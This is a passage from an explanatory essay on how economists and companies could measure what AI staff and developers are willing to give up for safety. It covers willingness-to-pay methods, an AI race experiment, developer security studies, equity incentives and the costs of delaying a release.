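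Some of these influences widen the gap and others narrow it, and nobody has measured their size among AI staff. A ratio of stated to actual willingness borrowed from consumer or environmental studies is therefore best used to check whether a conclusion would hold if staff were overstating their willingness. If staff say they would wait ten weeks for a two-week test, they would still support it at any ratio below 5, and a company could be fairly confident that they want the test. If they say three weeks, any ratio above 1.5 would reverse the conclusion, so the company can't rely on a borrowed ratio to decide whether they want it.

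A single ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay can't show which group of staff is more willing to pay. Suppose security staff say they would wait four weeks for a safety procedure and product staff say two. Dividing both figures by 1.35 still leaves the security staff's figure twice as large. But if the security staff overstate by a factor of two and the product staff don't overstate at all, both groups would really wait two weeks. Researchers would have to measure the gap between stated and actual willingness to pay separately in each group, using decisions that the staff know are real.

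## Experiments with real stakes, rivals and deadlines

An experiment can give staff small decisions that they know are real. The researcher pays people to do a task, lets them give up some of the pay for a safety check, and randomly varies the price of the check, the rival or the deadline. Nobody appears to have done this with staff of frontier developers, but researchers have tried parts of it on members of the public and freelance programmers.

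### Making a truthful answer pay

Suppose Anna has written some code for a researcher, who lets her spend part of her fee on an automatic check for dangerous faults. The check is worth $12 to her. If the researcher asks for the most she would pay and then charges her whatever she answers, she should say less than $12, because she gains nothing by buying at $12. If her answer has no consequences, she can name any amount.

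The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, solves both problems. It uses the same rule as the earlier juicer example. Anna states the most she would pay for the check, and a computer then draws a price between $0 and $20, with every price equally likely. She buys the check at that price only if it is no higher than her maximum.

| Price drawn | Anna says $8 | Anna says $12 (the truth) | Anna says $16 |
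|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Buys, gains $6 | Buys, gains $6 | Buys, gains $6 |
| $10 | Doesn't buy | Buys, gains $2 | Buys, gains $2 |
| $14 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Buys, loses $2 |
| $18 | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

If Anna says $8, she misses a good purchase when the price is $10, and if she says $16, she has to make a bad one when the price is $14. A false figure never leaves her better off than the true one, whatever the price, so she doesn't need to guess what the computer will draw.

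The cost of a small mistake is tiny, however. If the check is worth $v$ to Anna and she states $b$, her average gain is

$$G(b) = \frac{1}{20}\int_0^b (v - p)\,dp = \frac{vb - b^2/2}{20}$$

With $v = 12$, she gains $3.60 on average by telling the truth and $3.20 by saying either $8 or $16. An error of one dollar costs her only 2.5 cents, so someone who finds the rule confusing has little reason to work it out. Researchers need to explain the rule, let people practise and test their understanding, much as the PRISM-X researchers did.

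The meaning of Anna's $12 also depends on who would suffer from a fault. Suppose a fault would cost Anna $50 of her own pay, and the check lowers the chance of one from 30% to 10%. The check then saves her $10 on average, and the other $2 may reflect a dislike of risk. If the fault would instead take $50 from a charity, her $12 would measure concern for other people. A safety test at a frontier developer mainly protects other people, and an experiment in which participants protect only their own money doesn't measure what they would pay to do that.

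### A race between two players

Anna makes her choice alone, but an AI company has to consider its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired members of the public, recruited through Prolific, and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.

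Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff. Two players who both chose Safe earned one unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned two each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. A unit was worth only two pence. The main reward was a prize of 100 units, or £2, for the player who had gone furthest, and players who tied shared it. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so it would last nine rounds on average.

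The danger was a "setback" that could wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. Its probability depended on the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe:

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe choices}}{\text{rounds played}}$$

The maximum risk, $p_{\max}$, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback applied to players who tied for first place but not to losers.

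The table gives a player's average earnings under these rules when a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe.

| Player's Unsafe choices | Outcome | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tie | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| One | Win | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |
| All nine | Win | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |

A single Unsafe choice wins the race and carries a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group. The maximum risk hardly matters to someone who chooses Unsafe once, though it matters a great deal to someone who always does. So the rules gave players in every group a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

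### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round on.

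| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices | Share of participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than players in either of the other groups, with a corrected p-value just under 0.05 in each simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group to their original plan only after seeing that players didn't behave as their first model predicted. The three groups also took part on different dates and came from different mixes of countries. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

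After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed regression, for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average, an Unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient 0.607; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio about 1.3 to 2.7). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

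Nobody had predicted this pattern, and its size depends on the statistical model. The researchers had preregistered another regression, which tests the effect of risk preferences and gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that regression, the coefficient for the opponent's last move was only 0.282 (odds ratio 1.3, p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from differences between pairs. Two players might also grow bolder at the same time for a shared reason, such as knowing that the race could soon end. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

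The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. They report that players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the coefficients in the most detailed regression imply that this depended on what had just happened:

| Previous round | Change in the log-odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
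| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

Being ahead was significantly associated with safer play only after both players had chosen Safe, and then only barely (p = 0.048). The association was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the regression. In a simpler regression without the interactions, the estimate for being ahead was slightly positive.

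Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population in which some players always choose the same move and others copy their opponent's last move. The model reproduces the general pattern of results across the three groups. But they selected the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match does not independently test whether players copy each other.

For AI companies, the most useful lesson may be about survey design. In the invented choice experiment described earlier, engineers were told when the closest rival would release its model, but not whether the rival had tested it. If people respond to a rival's carelessness as well as its speed, engineers might accept a three-week delay when the rival has waited for an outside test, but only a one-week delay when it has not.

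The race can't show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone. Players' choices also couldn't harm third parties. At worst, a winner lost a few pounds, whereas an accident with a frontier model could injure people who had no part in the decision. Company staff might be more careful because others are at risk, or less careful because they would not bear the loss themselves.

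### Paying developers for security

Unlike choosing a button marked "Safe", following a safety procedure in real development takes skill and effort, because somebody has to remember, understand and carry out the extra work. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, studied such work by hiring freelance programmers for what looked like an ordinary job.

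The researchers posed as a start-up that ran a social network for sports photos and had just lost its developer. They asked freelancers to finish the code that registers new users and stores their passwords. Storing passwords securely means "hashing" them, or turning them into strings of characters that a thief can't easily turn back. The researchers offered €100 or €200, and told only some freelancers that they wanted secure storage. At the end they revealed the study and paid everyone €200.

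| Offer | Freelancers who accepted | First submissions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| €100, security requested | 11 of 31 | 5 of 9 |
| €200, security requested | 14 of 20 | 8 of 12 |
| €100, security not mentioned | 12 of 18 | 1 of 11 |
| €200, security not mentioned | 11 of 14 | 3 of 10 |

Asking for security made a large difference. When participants were asked for it, 13 of 21 first submissions were secure, compared with 4 of 21 when they were not. Higher pay may also have helped. Half the submissions in the €200 groups were secure, compared with 30% in the €100 groups, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. With about ten people in each group, the study could detect only large effects.

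The acceptance rates are a better guide to the price of security. Significantly more freelancers accepted €200 than €100 when the researchers asked for security. Linear interpolation between the two rates suggests that half would have accepted about €142. Without the request, two-thirds were willing to work for €100. The request therefore seems to have raised the typical fee by more than €40, although the groups are too small for a precise estimate. This estimate of willingness to accept comes from real job offers rather than hypothetical questions.

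Many people turned down the €100 job that mentioned security, which also complicates the comparison of code quality. Those who accepted were no longer a random sample of the freelancers the researchers had approached. They may have been unusually confident, or unaware of how much work the job involved. An experiment at an AI company would have the same problem if staff could decline to take part after seeing the pay.

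When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers asked for a secure version. Adding one took a median of a little over three hours. One man called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, using an outdated method. Another wanted €20 more. People can evidently differ widely in how much work they think a request for "security" involves, and AI engineers can differ in the same way about "an outside test."

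### When people skip a step they say they would take

The password jobs can also be used to compare what developers say with what they do. In earlier laboratory studies with students, 15 of the 28 who failed to store passwords securely said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. The freelancers believed they had a real employer, and they behaved much like the students. Four of the freelancers who were not asked for secure storage stored passwords securely, compared with none of 20 students, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire after the job, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had first sent in insecure code.

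Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 80 freelancers who knew that it was research. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of four groups: one was told to store passwords securely, one to use an AI assistant, one to do both, and one was given neither instruction. First submissions left passwords readable for 15 people given neither instruction and 17 told only to use AI, compared with 3 told only about security and 6 told to do both.

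Of the 40 freelancers told to store passwords securely, 31 (77.5%) said they would have done it anyway. But of the 40 who were not told to, only 6 (15%) protected the passwords in a working first submission. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so most of the 31 were probably wrong about what they would have done. They answered after finishing the task, when the right choice was obvious, and some may have wanted to look competent to a potential client.

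The 15% understates the share of freelancers who were willing to do the extra work. When the researchers asked 41 freelancers to fix readable passwords, 35 revised their code. Others tried to protect the passwords but failed, including several in both studies who used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse, and thought it made the passwords safe.

An engineer at a frontier developer may likewise forget a safety test, assume that another team will do it, or run it badly. A checklist would help if she forgot, and training would help if she ran it badly, but neither would do much if she thought the test wasn't worth her time.

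Freelancers are an imperfect guide to company staff, who have colleagues to review their work and a reputation inside the company. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) widened the comparison to students, freelancers and company developers. However, storing a password is a routine step with a known solution. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is much less settled, so a willing and skilled engineer might still not know when she had done enough.

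### Working against the clock

The freelancers could take several days, while a team about to launch a model may have only hours. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) studied how time pressure affects people's willingness to check an answer for themselves. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw an AI system's recommendation before they decided, some only after making a first decision, some saw none and some got a mixture. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, so people who accepted it without checking made avoidable mistakes.

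In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. In half the conditions, participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that pressed them to finish each puzzle. Among these participants, those who saw the recommendation first were faster and accepted more wrong answers than the others. The researchers found no such difference among participants without timers. Time pressure thus made people check less when they saw the recommendation first.

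An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off over four five-minute periods. Participants changed how they worked when the timers first appeared, and kept working in much the same way after the timers were gone. If deadlines at work have a similar effect, engineers who have just been through a rushed launch may treat the next safety check as though they were still in a hurry. A survey of them that week might get different answers from one a month later.

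Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too heavily on the AI system in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. A group average would hide this difference between people. They cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that time pressure could increase or reduce reliance on AI advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

These findings don't measure how much time people would give up to check an AI system's recommendations, because the puzzles offered no safety procedure that took a known number of minutes. Relying on the AI system was also often sensible, since it saved time when the recommendation was right. People may also respond differently to a deadline of minutes than to one of weeks, because an engineer facing a launch next month has time to ask for help or move the date, while someone with seconds left can only guess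 or give up.

### Asking AI engineers first, then paying them

Researchers could combine the best features of these studies in one experiment with AI engineers. The engineers would first say how much time they would give up for a safety check, then do a paid job in which they could choose to give up that time. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. The researcher surveys 100 engineers. Among other questions, she describes a job in which they adapt a small AI model for a client, and asks for the most minutes of bonus time they would give up to check it for harmful answers.
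2. Two weeks later, the same engineers do that job. Each receives $150, plus a bonus of up to $90 that falls by $1 for every minute that the check takes.
3. Before submitting the model, each engineer again names a maximum number of minutes. A computer draws a length between 0 and 90 minutes. If the length is no greater than her figure, the check runs and uses up that much of her bonus. Otherwise she submits the model unchecked.
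4. The researcher then tests every model. If a model gives a harmful answer, a charity loses $100 that the researcher had set aside for it.

The third step is to run the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with minutes instead of dollars. A random wait for a shared machine could vary how long the same check takes, so that participants would not assume a longer check is more thorough.

The risk falls on the charity rather than the engineer, unlike in the AI race experiment. Suppose the instructions state that 30% of unchecked models give a harmful answer and that the check reduces this to 6%. The check then saves the charity an average of 0.24 × $100 = $24. An engineer who cared about the charity's money as much as her own would give up 24 minutes. One who gave up only 12 minutes would value a dollar lost by the charity at about 50 cents of her own.

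Suppose the average is 30 minutes in the survey and 18 in the real job, so the ratio of stated to real willingness is 1.67 and the average gap is 12 minutes. Because each engineer answers twice, the researcher can subtract one answer from the other, which removes much of the variation between people. If the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 8 to 16 minutes. Even with 40 engineers, the interval would be about 6 to 18 minutes and exclude zero, so this kind of experiment could work with far fewer people than a choice experiment needs. Comparing 20 security specialists with 20 product engineers would be harder, because the difference between their average gaps would have a margin of error of about 12 minutes.

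Surveying engineers before the paid job could change how they act during it. In a pilot for the study by Yardim and colleagues, one student read the final questionnaire before starting the task and learned that security mattered. Engineers who said "30 minutes" in the survey might also try to match that answer. To test this, the researcher could give the paid job to another 50 engineers who had not taken the survey. If they also gave up about 18 minutes, the survey probably had little effect. She could offer the check to a further group without drawing attention to it, to see how many engineers think of safety unprompted.

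The researcher could tell the engineers that the task is for research instead of posing as a client. Yardim and colleagues told their freelancers, because a replication by Danilova and colleagues had found that this made no difference to security behaviour in the password task. The costs would be manageable, at $36,000 to pay 150 engineers the full $240 each and up to $15,000 for the charity. Yardim and colleagues paid the same total per person, but to freelance programmers. Staff at a frontier developer may find $1 a minute too little to matter and run every check, in which case the researcher would have to raise the bonus or offer time off instead. Some would also need their employer's permission to take part.

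The resulting ratio would describe engineers giving up their own time and money, so it could replace the borrowed consumer ratio in a survey about unpaid evenings or lost bonuses. Applying it to the earlier three-week estimate would be riskier, because the company bears most of the cost of a delayed release and executives usually make the decision.

The researcher could add a rival by having each engineer compete against an earlier participant's recorded time and paying $50 for finishing sooner. She would randomly choose whether that participant had run the check or skipped it, and tell the engineer which. Since the engineer could not influence the recording, any difference between the two groups would be due to what the rival had done. The AI race experiment could not establish this. Two more groups would work without a rival, one of them against a tight deadline. Each engineer should face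 only one of these conditions, because habits formed under a deadline may persist after it is lifted.

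## What staff give up in pay, equity and jobs

When AI companies' staff choose an employer, change teams or resign, they have far more at stake than the few hundred dollars an experiment can offer. Economists have long used pay to estimate what workers will give up for better conditions, and they could use the same reasoning to estimate what AI staff will give up to work somewhere more careful. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, so the public evidence is mainly a few resignations.

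### Reading a valuation from pay

Suppose Anna has two job offers that differ only in pay and in whether the company sends its models to an outside tester. The company that uses outside testing offers $370,000 a year, and the other offers $400,000. If Anna takes the lower offer, the outside testing is worth at least $30,000 a year to her. Economists call a pay gap that makes up for a difference in working conditions a compensating differential.

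Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of this research, treats the wage as what remains of an employer's spending on a worker after it has paid for everything else the worker values about the job. In simplified form:

$$w = C(s) - \sum_k c_k a_k + \varepsilon$$

$C(s)$ is the total the employer must spend to attract someone with skill $s$. Each $a_k$ is the amount of an amenity, such as health insurance or flexible hours, and $c_k$ is what a unit of it costs. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers whatever else affects the wage. To estimate the value of a safety procedure, an economist could compare pay across many people and jobs:

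$$\ln w_{ij} = a + b s_i + \delta S_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the pay of person $i$ in job $j$, and $S_j$ is 1 if the employer follows the procedure and 0 if not. If $\delta$ is −0.08, people with the same measured skill earn about 8% less at employers that follow the procedure.

All the staff who care about a safety procedure benefit from it at once, so the value each of them places on it can be added together. If 2,000 employees would each accept $150 less a year to work for a company that runs the outside test, the total would cover the tester's $300,000 fee but fall far short of two weeks of lost sales.

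### Why pay comparisons mislead

The most sought-after engineers can demand both high pay and a careful employer. If the economist can't measure skill well, careful employers will seem to pay more, and $\delta$ may be positive even if every engineer would take a pay cut for safety. For example, Mas reports that jobs which allow working from home pay more in ordinary wage comparisons, as if workers disliked it, but that in choice experiments workers on average accept lower pay to have it.

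Comparing several job offers to the same person removes differences in skill. Mas describes how Stern (2004) did this with biologists who had just finished their PhDs. Jobs that gave a biologist more room to do science paid less than that biologist's other offers. The pattern disappeared when Stern compared offers across different people, because candidates who were offered high pay everywhere were also more likely to receive science-oriented offers.

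Another difficulty is that engineers who care little about safety will tend to take the jobs at careless companies. Suppose these companies have 20 jobs to fill, and 100 engineers could do them. Twenty would want an extra $5,000 to work there, and the other 80 would want an extra $50,000. The companies need to pay only $5,000 extra, although the average engineer would want $41,000. This pay gap can also shrink without anyone's values changing. As Mas explains for dangerous work, when employers make some jobs safer, the remaining dangerous jobs go to people who mind the danger less.

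The wage equation also assumes that people can choose among many employers. Few companies train frontier models, and an engineer with only one offer can't trade pay for safety. Successful companies may also offer both higher pay and more safety. In every study of this that Mas knows of, higher-paying firms also tended to have better amenities, whereas a simple trade between pay and conditions would give them worse ones.

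Even two job offers to the same engineer rarely differ only in safety. The more careful company may also have more interesting research, or shares that recruits expect to rise. Economists therefore have to count equity and benefits as well as salary. Mas cites Lee and Taylor, who found that when safety inspections made workplaces safer, up to 40% of the resulting cut in compensation was in fringe benefits.

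### A cleaner estimate from a benefit rule

*Willingness to Pay for Workplace Safety* (Anelli and Koenig, 2021) relies on how much people in US restaurants, shops and other small businesses chose to work as the risk of dying from Covid-19 rose and fell, rather than on their wages.

From late March to the end of July 2020, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. People who still had some work could receive it if they earned less than a limit set by their state, but anyone who earned a dollar over it lost the whole $600. A person earning $400 a week was under the limit in California and over it in Florida. Because the limits differed, Anelli and Koenig could compare people with the same earnings but different incentives, using time-clock app records for 6,861 hourly workers in 21 states.

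The $600 gave workers near the limit a reason to cut their hours, and the number who did so shows how strongly they responded to money. More dangerous work gave them a further reason, so more of them should have dropped below the limit. In Anelli and Koenig's model, danger lowers the reward for working much as a tax on earnings would. Dividing the extra response to danger by the response to money therefore gives willingness to pay as a share of income.

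The supplement raised the share of workers in the earnings bands just below the limit, and lowered it in the bands just above, by an average of 1.044 percentage points. When the risk of death was one standard deviation higher, the shift was 0.353 points larger:

$$\text{WTP} = \frac{0.353}{1.044} \approx 34\% \text{ of weekly income}$$

Workers would give up about $216 a week to lower their risk of dying by one standard deviation, or about 31 deaths per million workers each week. That is a large change, since the rate in fishing and hunting, the most dangerous US occupation, is 28. Workers would therefore give up about 1% of a week's income to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying that week.

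The shift did not appear among workers who couldn't get the supplement at that limit. The estimate was between 31% and 34% after controlling for local conditions, industry and individual differences. In a later version, *Willingness to pay for workplace amenities* (2025), Anelli and Koenig report that workers would give up 9% of their earnings to cut the weekly risk by one in 100,000. The earlier figures imply about 11% for the same cut.

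Anelli and Koenig's ordinary wage regression on the 2020 data put the value of the same one-standard-deviation change in risk at only 0.5% of income, and the result was not statistically significant. They think wages adjusted too slowly to reflect the danger. AI salaries may be just as slow to reflect a change in a company's safety procedures, so comparing them could greatly understate how much staff care about those procedures.

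Estimates of how much workers value safety also depend on the risk they believe they face. Workers greatly overestimated their risk of dying from Covid-19. Their choices imply a value of $6.9 million per death avoided if calculated with the actual risk, but $2.6 million with the risk they believed they faced. Nobody knows the actual risk from a frontier model, so an economist would have to ask staff what they believe it is.

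The restaurant and shop workers were mainly protecting themselves. Anelli and Koenig calculate that concern about infecting others made up less than 1% of the estimate, but to get this figure they assumed that workers cared as much about their own household members as about themselves. They didn't measure how much anyone would give up for strangers.

An outside test, by contrast, mainly protects other people. Suppose a test lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by one in a million. At Anelli and Koenig's price, an average worker in their sample would give up about $7 for the reduction in her own risk. With about eight billion people alive, the same test would save 8,000 lives on average. How much an engineer would pay for the test depends almost entirely on how much those other lives matter to her, so the 34% figure can't be applied to AI staff.

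### Two people who put equity at stake

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. OpenAI then required departing staff to sign it to keep equity they had already earned. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He may have kept the money, since AIWI describes it as at risk rather than lost and OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

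Risking $2 million is a smaller sacrifice than paying $2 million. If Kokotajlo had thought the chance of loss was 50%, his expected loss would have been $1 million. That figure understates the sacrifice, because the loss would have taken most of his family's wealth. The figures imply that his family had about $2.35 million and would have been left with $350,000. For someone who finds every halving of wealth equally bad, a 50% chance of that loss is as bad as losing about $1.44 million for certain.

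He was willing to lose the equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He could have left the company and signed the agreement, so his refusal doesn't show what leaving the job was worth to him. It also doesn't show how much he would pay for a safety procedure, because somebody who thought OpenAI's models were fairly safe might still give up a lot of money to avoid a lifelong promise of silence.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios that staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left with none (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He appears to have lost the grant for good, and its value isn't public. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

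Coxon could have waited two months and left with his first batch of equity. Leaving sooner therefore cost him that equity and two months' pay, less whatever he could earn elsewhere in that time. In return, he immediately stopped contributing to work he considered dangerous. He could also tell the public that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which may have made his warning more persuasive.

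Again, the sacrifice is hard to connect to a particular safety procedure. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in future.

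At best, the two cases give lower limits on what two unusual people would pay. They are known because both men went public, while someone who gives up $50,000 to leave quietly doesn't appear in any record. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22, only six of which name the person. An average over these cases would describe people who spoke up and whose stories became public.

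Equity can also be a small part of what such people lose. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed, according to AIWI. Others have done better, with three of the six named people founding organisations and one still working for the company he criticised. An employee deciding whether to speak out can't know which outcome to expect, so what she eventually loses is a poor measure of what she was prepared to risk.

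### Why those who stay may care as much

Employees can be seriously worried about AI and still stay at a developer. Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern is greater among more senior employees.

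An employee's decision to leave can be written as

$$v\Delta + d > L$$

where $v$ is what she would pay for a given reduction in risk, $\Delta$ is how many such reductions she thinks her departure would bring, $d$ is what she would pay simply to stop taking part, and $L$ is what she would lose by leaving. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same $v$. Anna thinks that her resignation would push the company to be more careful, so her $\Delta$ is positive. Ben thinks that somebody less careful would replace him, so his is negative. The more Ben values safety, the stronger his reason to stay.

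Coxon attributes similar reasoning to Anthropic as a whole, saying its staff understand the risks but believe no rival would act as responsibly. That belief is also convenient for anyone with valuable equity, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the belief or the equity keeps a person in the job.

### How equity makes delay expensive

AI companies commonly pay their staff, including the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, partly in equity. Suppose an evaluator holds $3 million in shares and expects a month's delay to lower their value by 2%. If she recommended the delay and the company followed her advice, she would expect to lose $60,000.

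Equity also gives her a reason to prevent accidents. If a serious incident would cut the share price by 40%, and the extra month of testing lowers the chance of one by two percentage points, the testing saves her 0.8% of her holding on average, or $24,000. She still loses $36,000 overall. Her shares give her no reason to prevent harm to other people that doesn't hurt the company, or harm that comes to light after she sells.

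The timing of a delay may also matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Staff who expect to sell their shares soon after a listing have more reason to worry about a delay just before it than about the same delay a year earlier.

One proposed remedy is to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash. If they also sold any shares they already held, they would neither gain nor lose when the share price moved. A common objection is that owning shares makes an evaluator's warnings more believable, because her colleagues know she means it when she recommends a delay that will cost her $36,000. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should act on the estimated risk, regardless of what the estimate cost the evaluator. That is a good rule, but a company under pressure may not follow it, and a visible sacrifice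 could then help an evaluator persuade her colleagues.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity might also make them outsiders. Colleagues may accept an unwelcome decision more readily from someone who has the same financial stake in the company. Cost is a weaker objection, because evaluators are a small part of the staff. Replacing $500,000 of yearly equity for each of 200 evaluators would take $100 million a year in cash, but the company would keep the shares.

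Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The executives who make the final decision usually hold far more equity than the people who run the tests. Paying only the testers in cash instead of equity might make their reports more honest without changing what executives do with them. Testers paid in cash can also still fear losing their jobs or missing a promotion.

A company could grant equity that pays out only if its AI proves safe and hugely beneficial, or pay a large prize to evaluators whose warnings prove correct. Under either scheme, somebody would have to judge the outcome, perhaps years later, and the evaluators would need an income in the meantime. A prize might also fail to reward the most useful warnings, those that lead a company to prevent a disaster, because nobody may ever be able to prove that the disaster was likely.

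### Data that would allow an estimate

Companies and recruiters already have much of the information economists would need to estimate what staff give up for safety. The most direct source would be a record of every offer each candidate received, including the ones they rejected. As in Stern's study of biologists, comparing offers to the same person would remove differences in skill, and the candidate's choice would add information about preferences. An engineer who turns down $500,000 from one company for $420,000 from another values the second job's other advantages at $80,000 or more.

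The economist would still have to separate how much staff value safety procedures from how much they value the rest of the job. This is nearly impossible with five or six frontier developers if every offer from a company comes with the same procedures, because their effect can't be distinguished from that of the company's reputation or prospects. Offers from teams with different procedures, or from before and after a company changed its procedures, would help.

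Internal transfers avoid some of these problems. When an engineer moves from a product team to a safety team, the employer and its shares stay the same, and an economist can compare the engineer's pay before and after. Mas considers job changes better evidence than changes in conditions within the same job, because wages adjust slowly. But if a company pays both teams on the same scale, the sacrifice would appear only in bonuses or slower promotion. The engineer may also have moved because she finds the research more interesting, much as Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for more scientific freedom.

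Vesting dates could play the part of the benefit limit in Anelli and Koenig's study, because leaving a day early can cost an employee a whole batch of equity. These dates depend on when people joined. If a company drops a safety procedure, some staff will be a week from their next batch and others several months away, for reasons unrelated to how much they care about safety. An economist could then model the chance that an employee leaves in a given month:

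$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_E E + \beta_S S)}}$$

$E$ is the equity due to vest within two months, in units of $100,000, and $S$ is 1 if the company has just dropped the procedure. Suppose $\beta_E$ is −0.20 and $\beta_S$ is 0.30. Dropping the procedure then raises the chance of leaving, and an extra 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 units of equity, or $150,000, would offset the increase. That amount is an estimate of willingness to accept, because the staff had the procedure and lost it.

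Such an estimate would need records from many employees, because few leave in any month. It would also reflect beliefs like Ben's, since people who think they can restore the procedure by staying won't leave over it. Dropping a procedure could change what staff expect their shares to be worth, which would affect departures even among people who don't care about safety. A rival that hires someone before a vesting date may replace the equity she gives up, so the economist would need to know the terms of her new contract before counting that equity as a sacrifice.

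## What companies give up in delay, money and staff time

A company's loss from holding back a model is harder to add up than the pay and shares an employee loses by resigning, because much of it is sales that never happen, which don't appear in the company's accounts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work to make it safer. Neither appears to have published the total cost, so outsiders have to estimate it from the length of each delay and what the company would otherwise have earned.

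### Turning a delay into money

Suppose a release slips by $d$ weeks. The cost of delay is

$$C = rd - P + Id + L$$

where $r$ is the extra revenue the new model would earn each week, $P$ is the part of that revenue the company merely collects later, $I$ is the weekly cost of idle staff and machines, and $L$ is what the company loses because rivals get ahead.

The sales lost to a delay are only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, because customers can keep paying for the old one in the meantime. If the new model would raise a company's revenue by $4 billion a year, or about $77 million a week, a two-week hold costs at most about $154 million in sales. The outside tester's $300,000 fee is about 0.2% of that. A tester who could do the same work in one week for ten times the fee would save the company about $74 million.

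Some of the $154 million may be delayed rather than lost. A customer who signs a one-year contract two weeks late still pays for a full year. If every customer had such a contract, the company would lose only the interest, which at 10% a year is about $0.6 million. But a customer who pays by use won't use the model twice as much afterwards to make up for the wait, so the company loses that revenue.

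The loss also depends on whether the next model is delayed. If its release date is fixed, the delayed model loses its last two weeks on the market, when sales have had time to build up. If the next model also slips, the company loses two weeks of that model's extra revenue as well. The limit of $154 million therefore applies only to a delay that doesn't push back later models.

With invented figures for the other parts, the total might look like this:

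| Part of the cost | Two-week hold |
|---|---|
| Extra sales | $154 million |
| Sales that the company makes later | −$50 million |
| Training machines left without work | $20 million |
| Customers who sign with a rival and stay for a year | $60 million |
| Total | $184 million |

Machines that would have served the new customers don't belong in the third row. The lost sales would have paid for them, so including them would count the same loss twice.

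It is also easy to overestimate the cost of leaving machines idle. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Two weeks at that rate would cost about $1.4 billion, far more than the lost sales in the example. But Anthropic would owe most of this with or without a pause. It has about $475 billion of computing commitments over the next decade and can't cancel most of them, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

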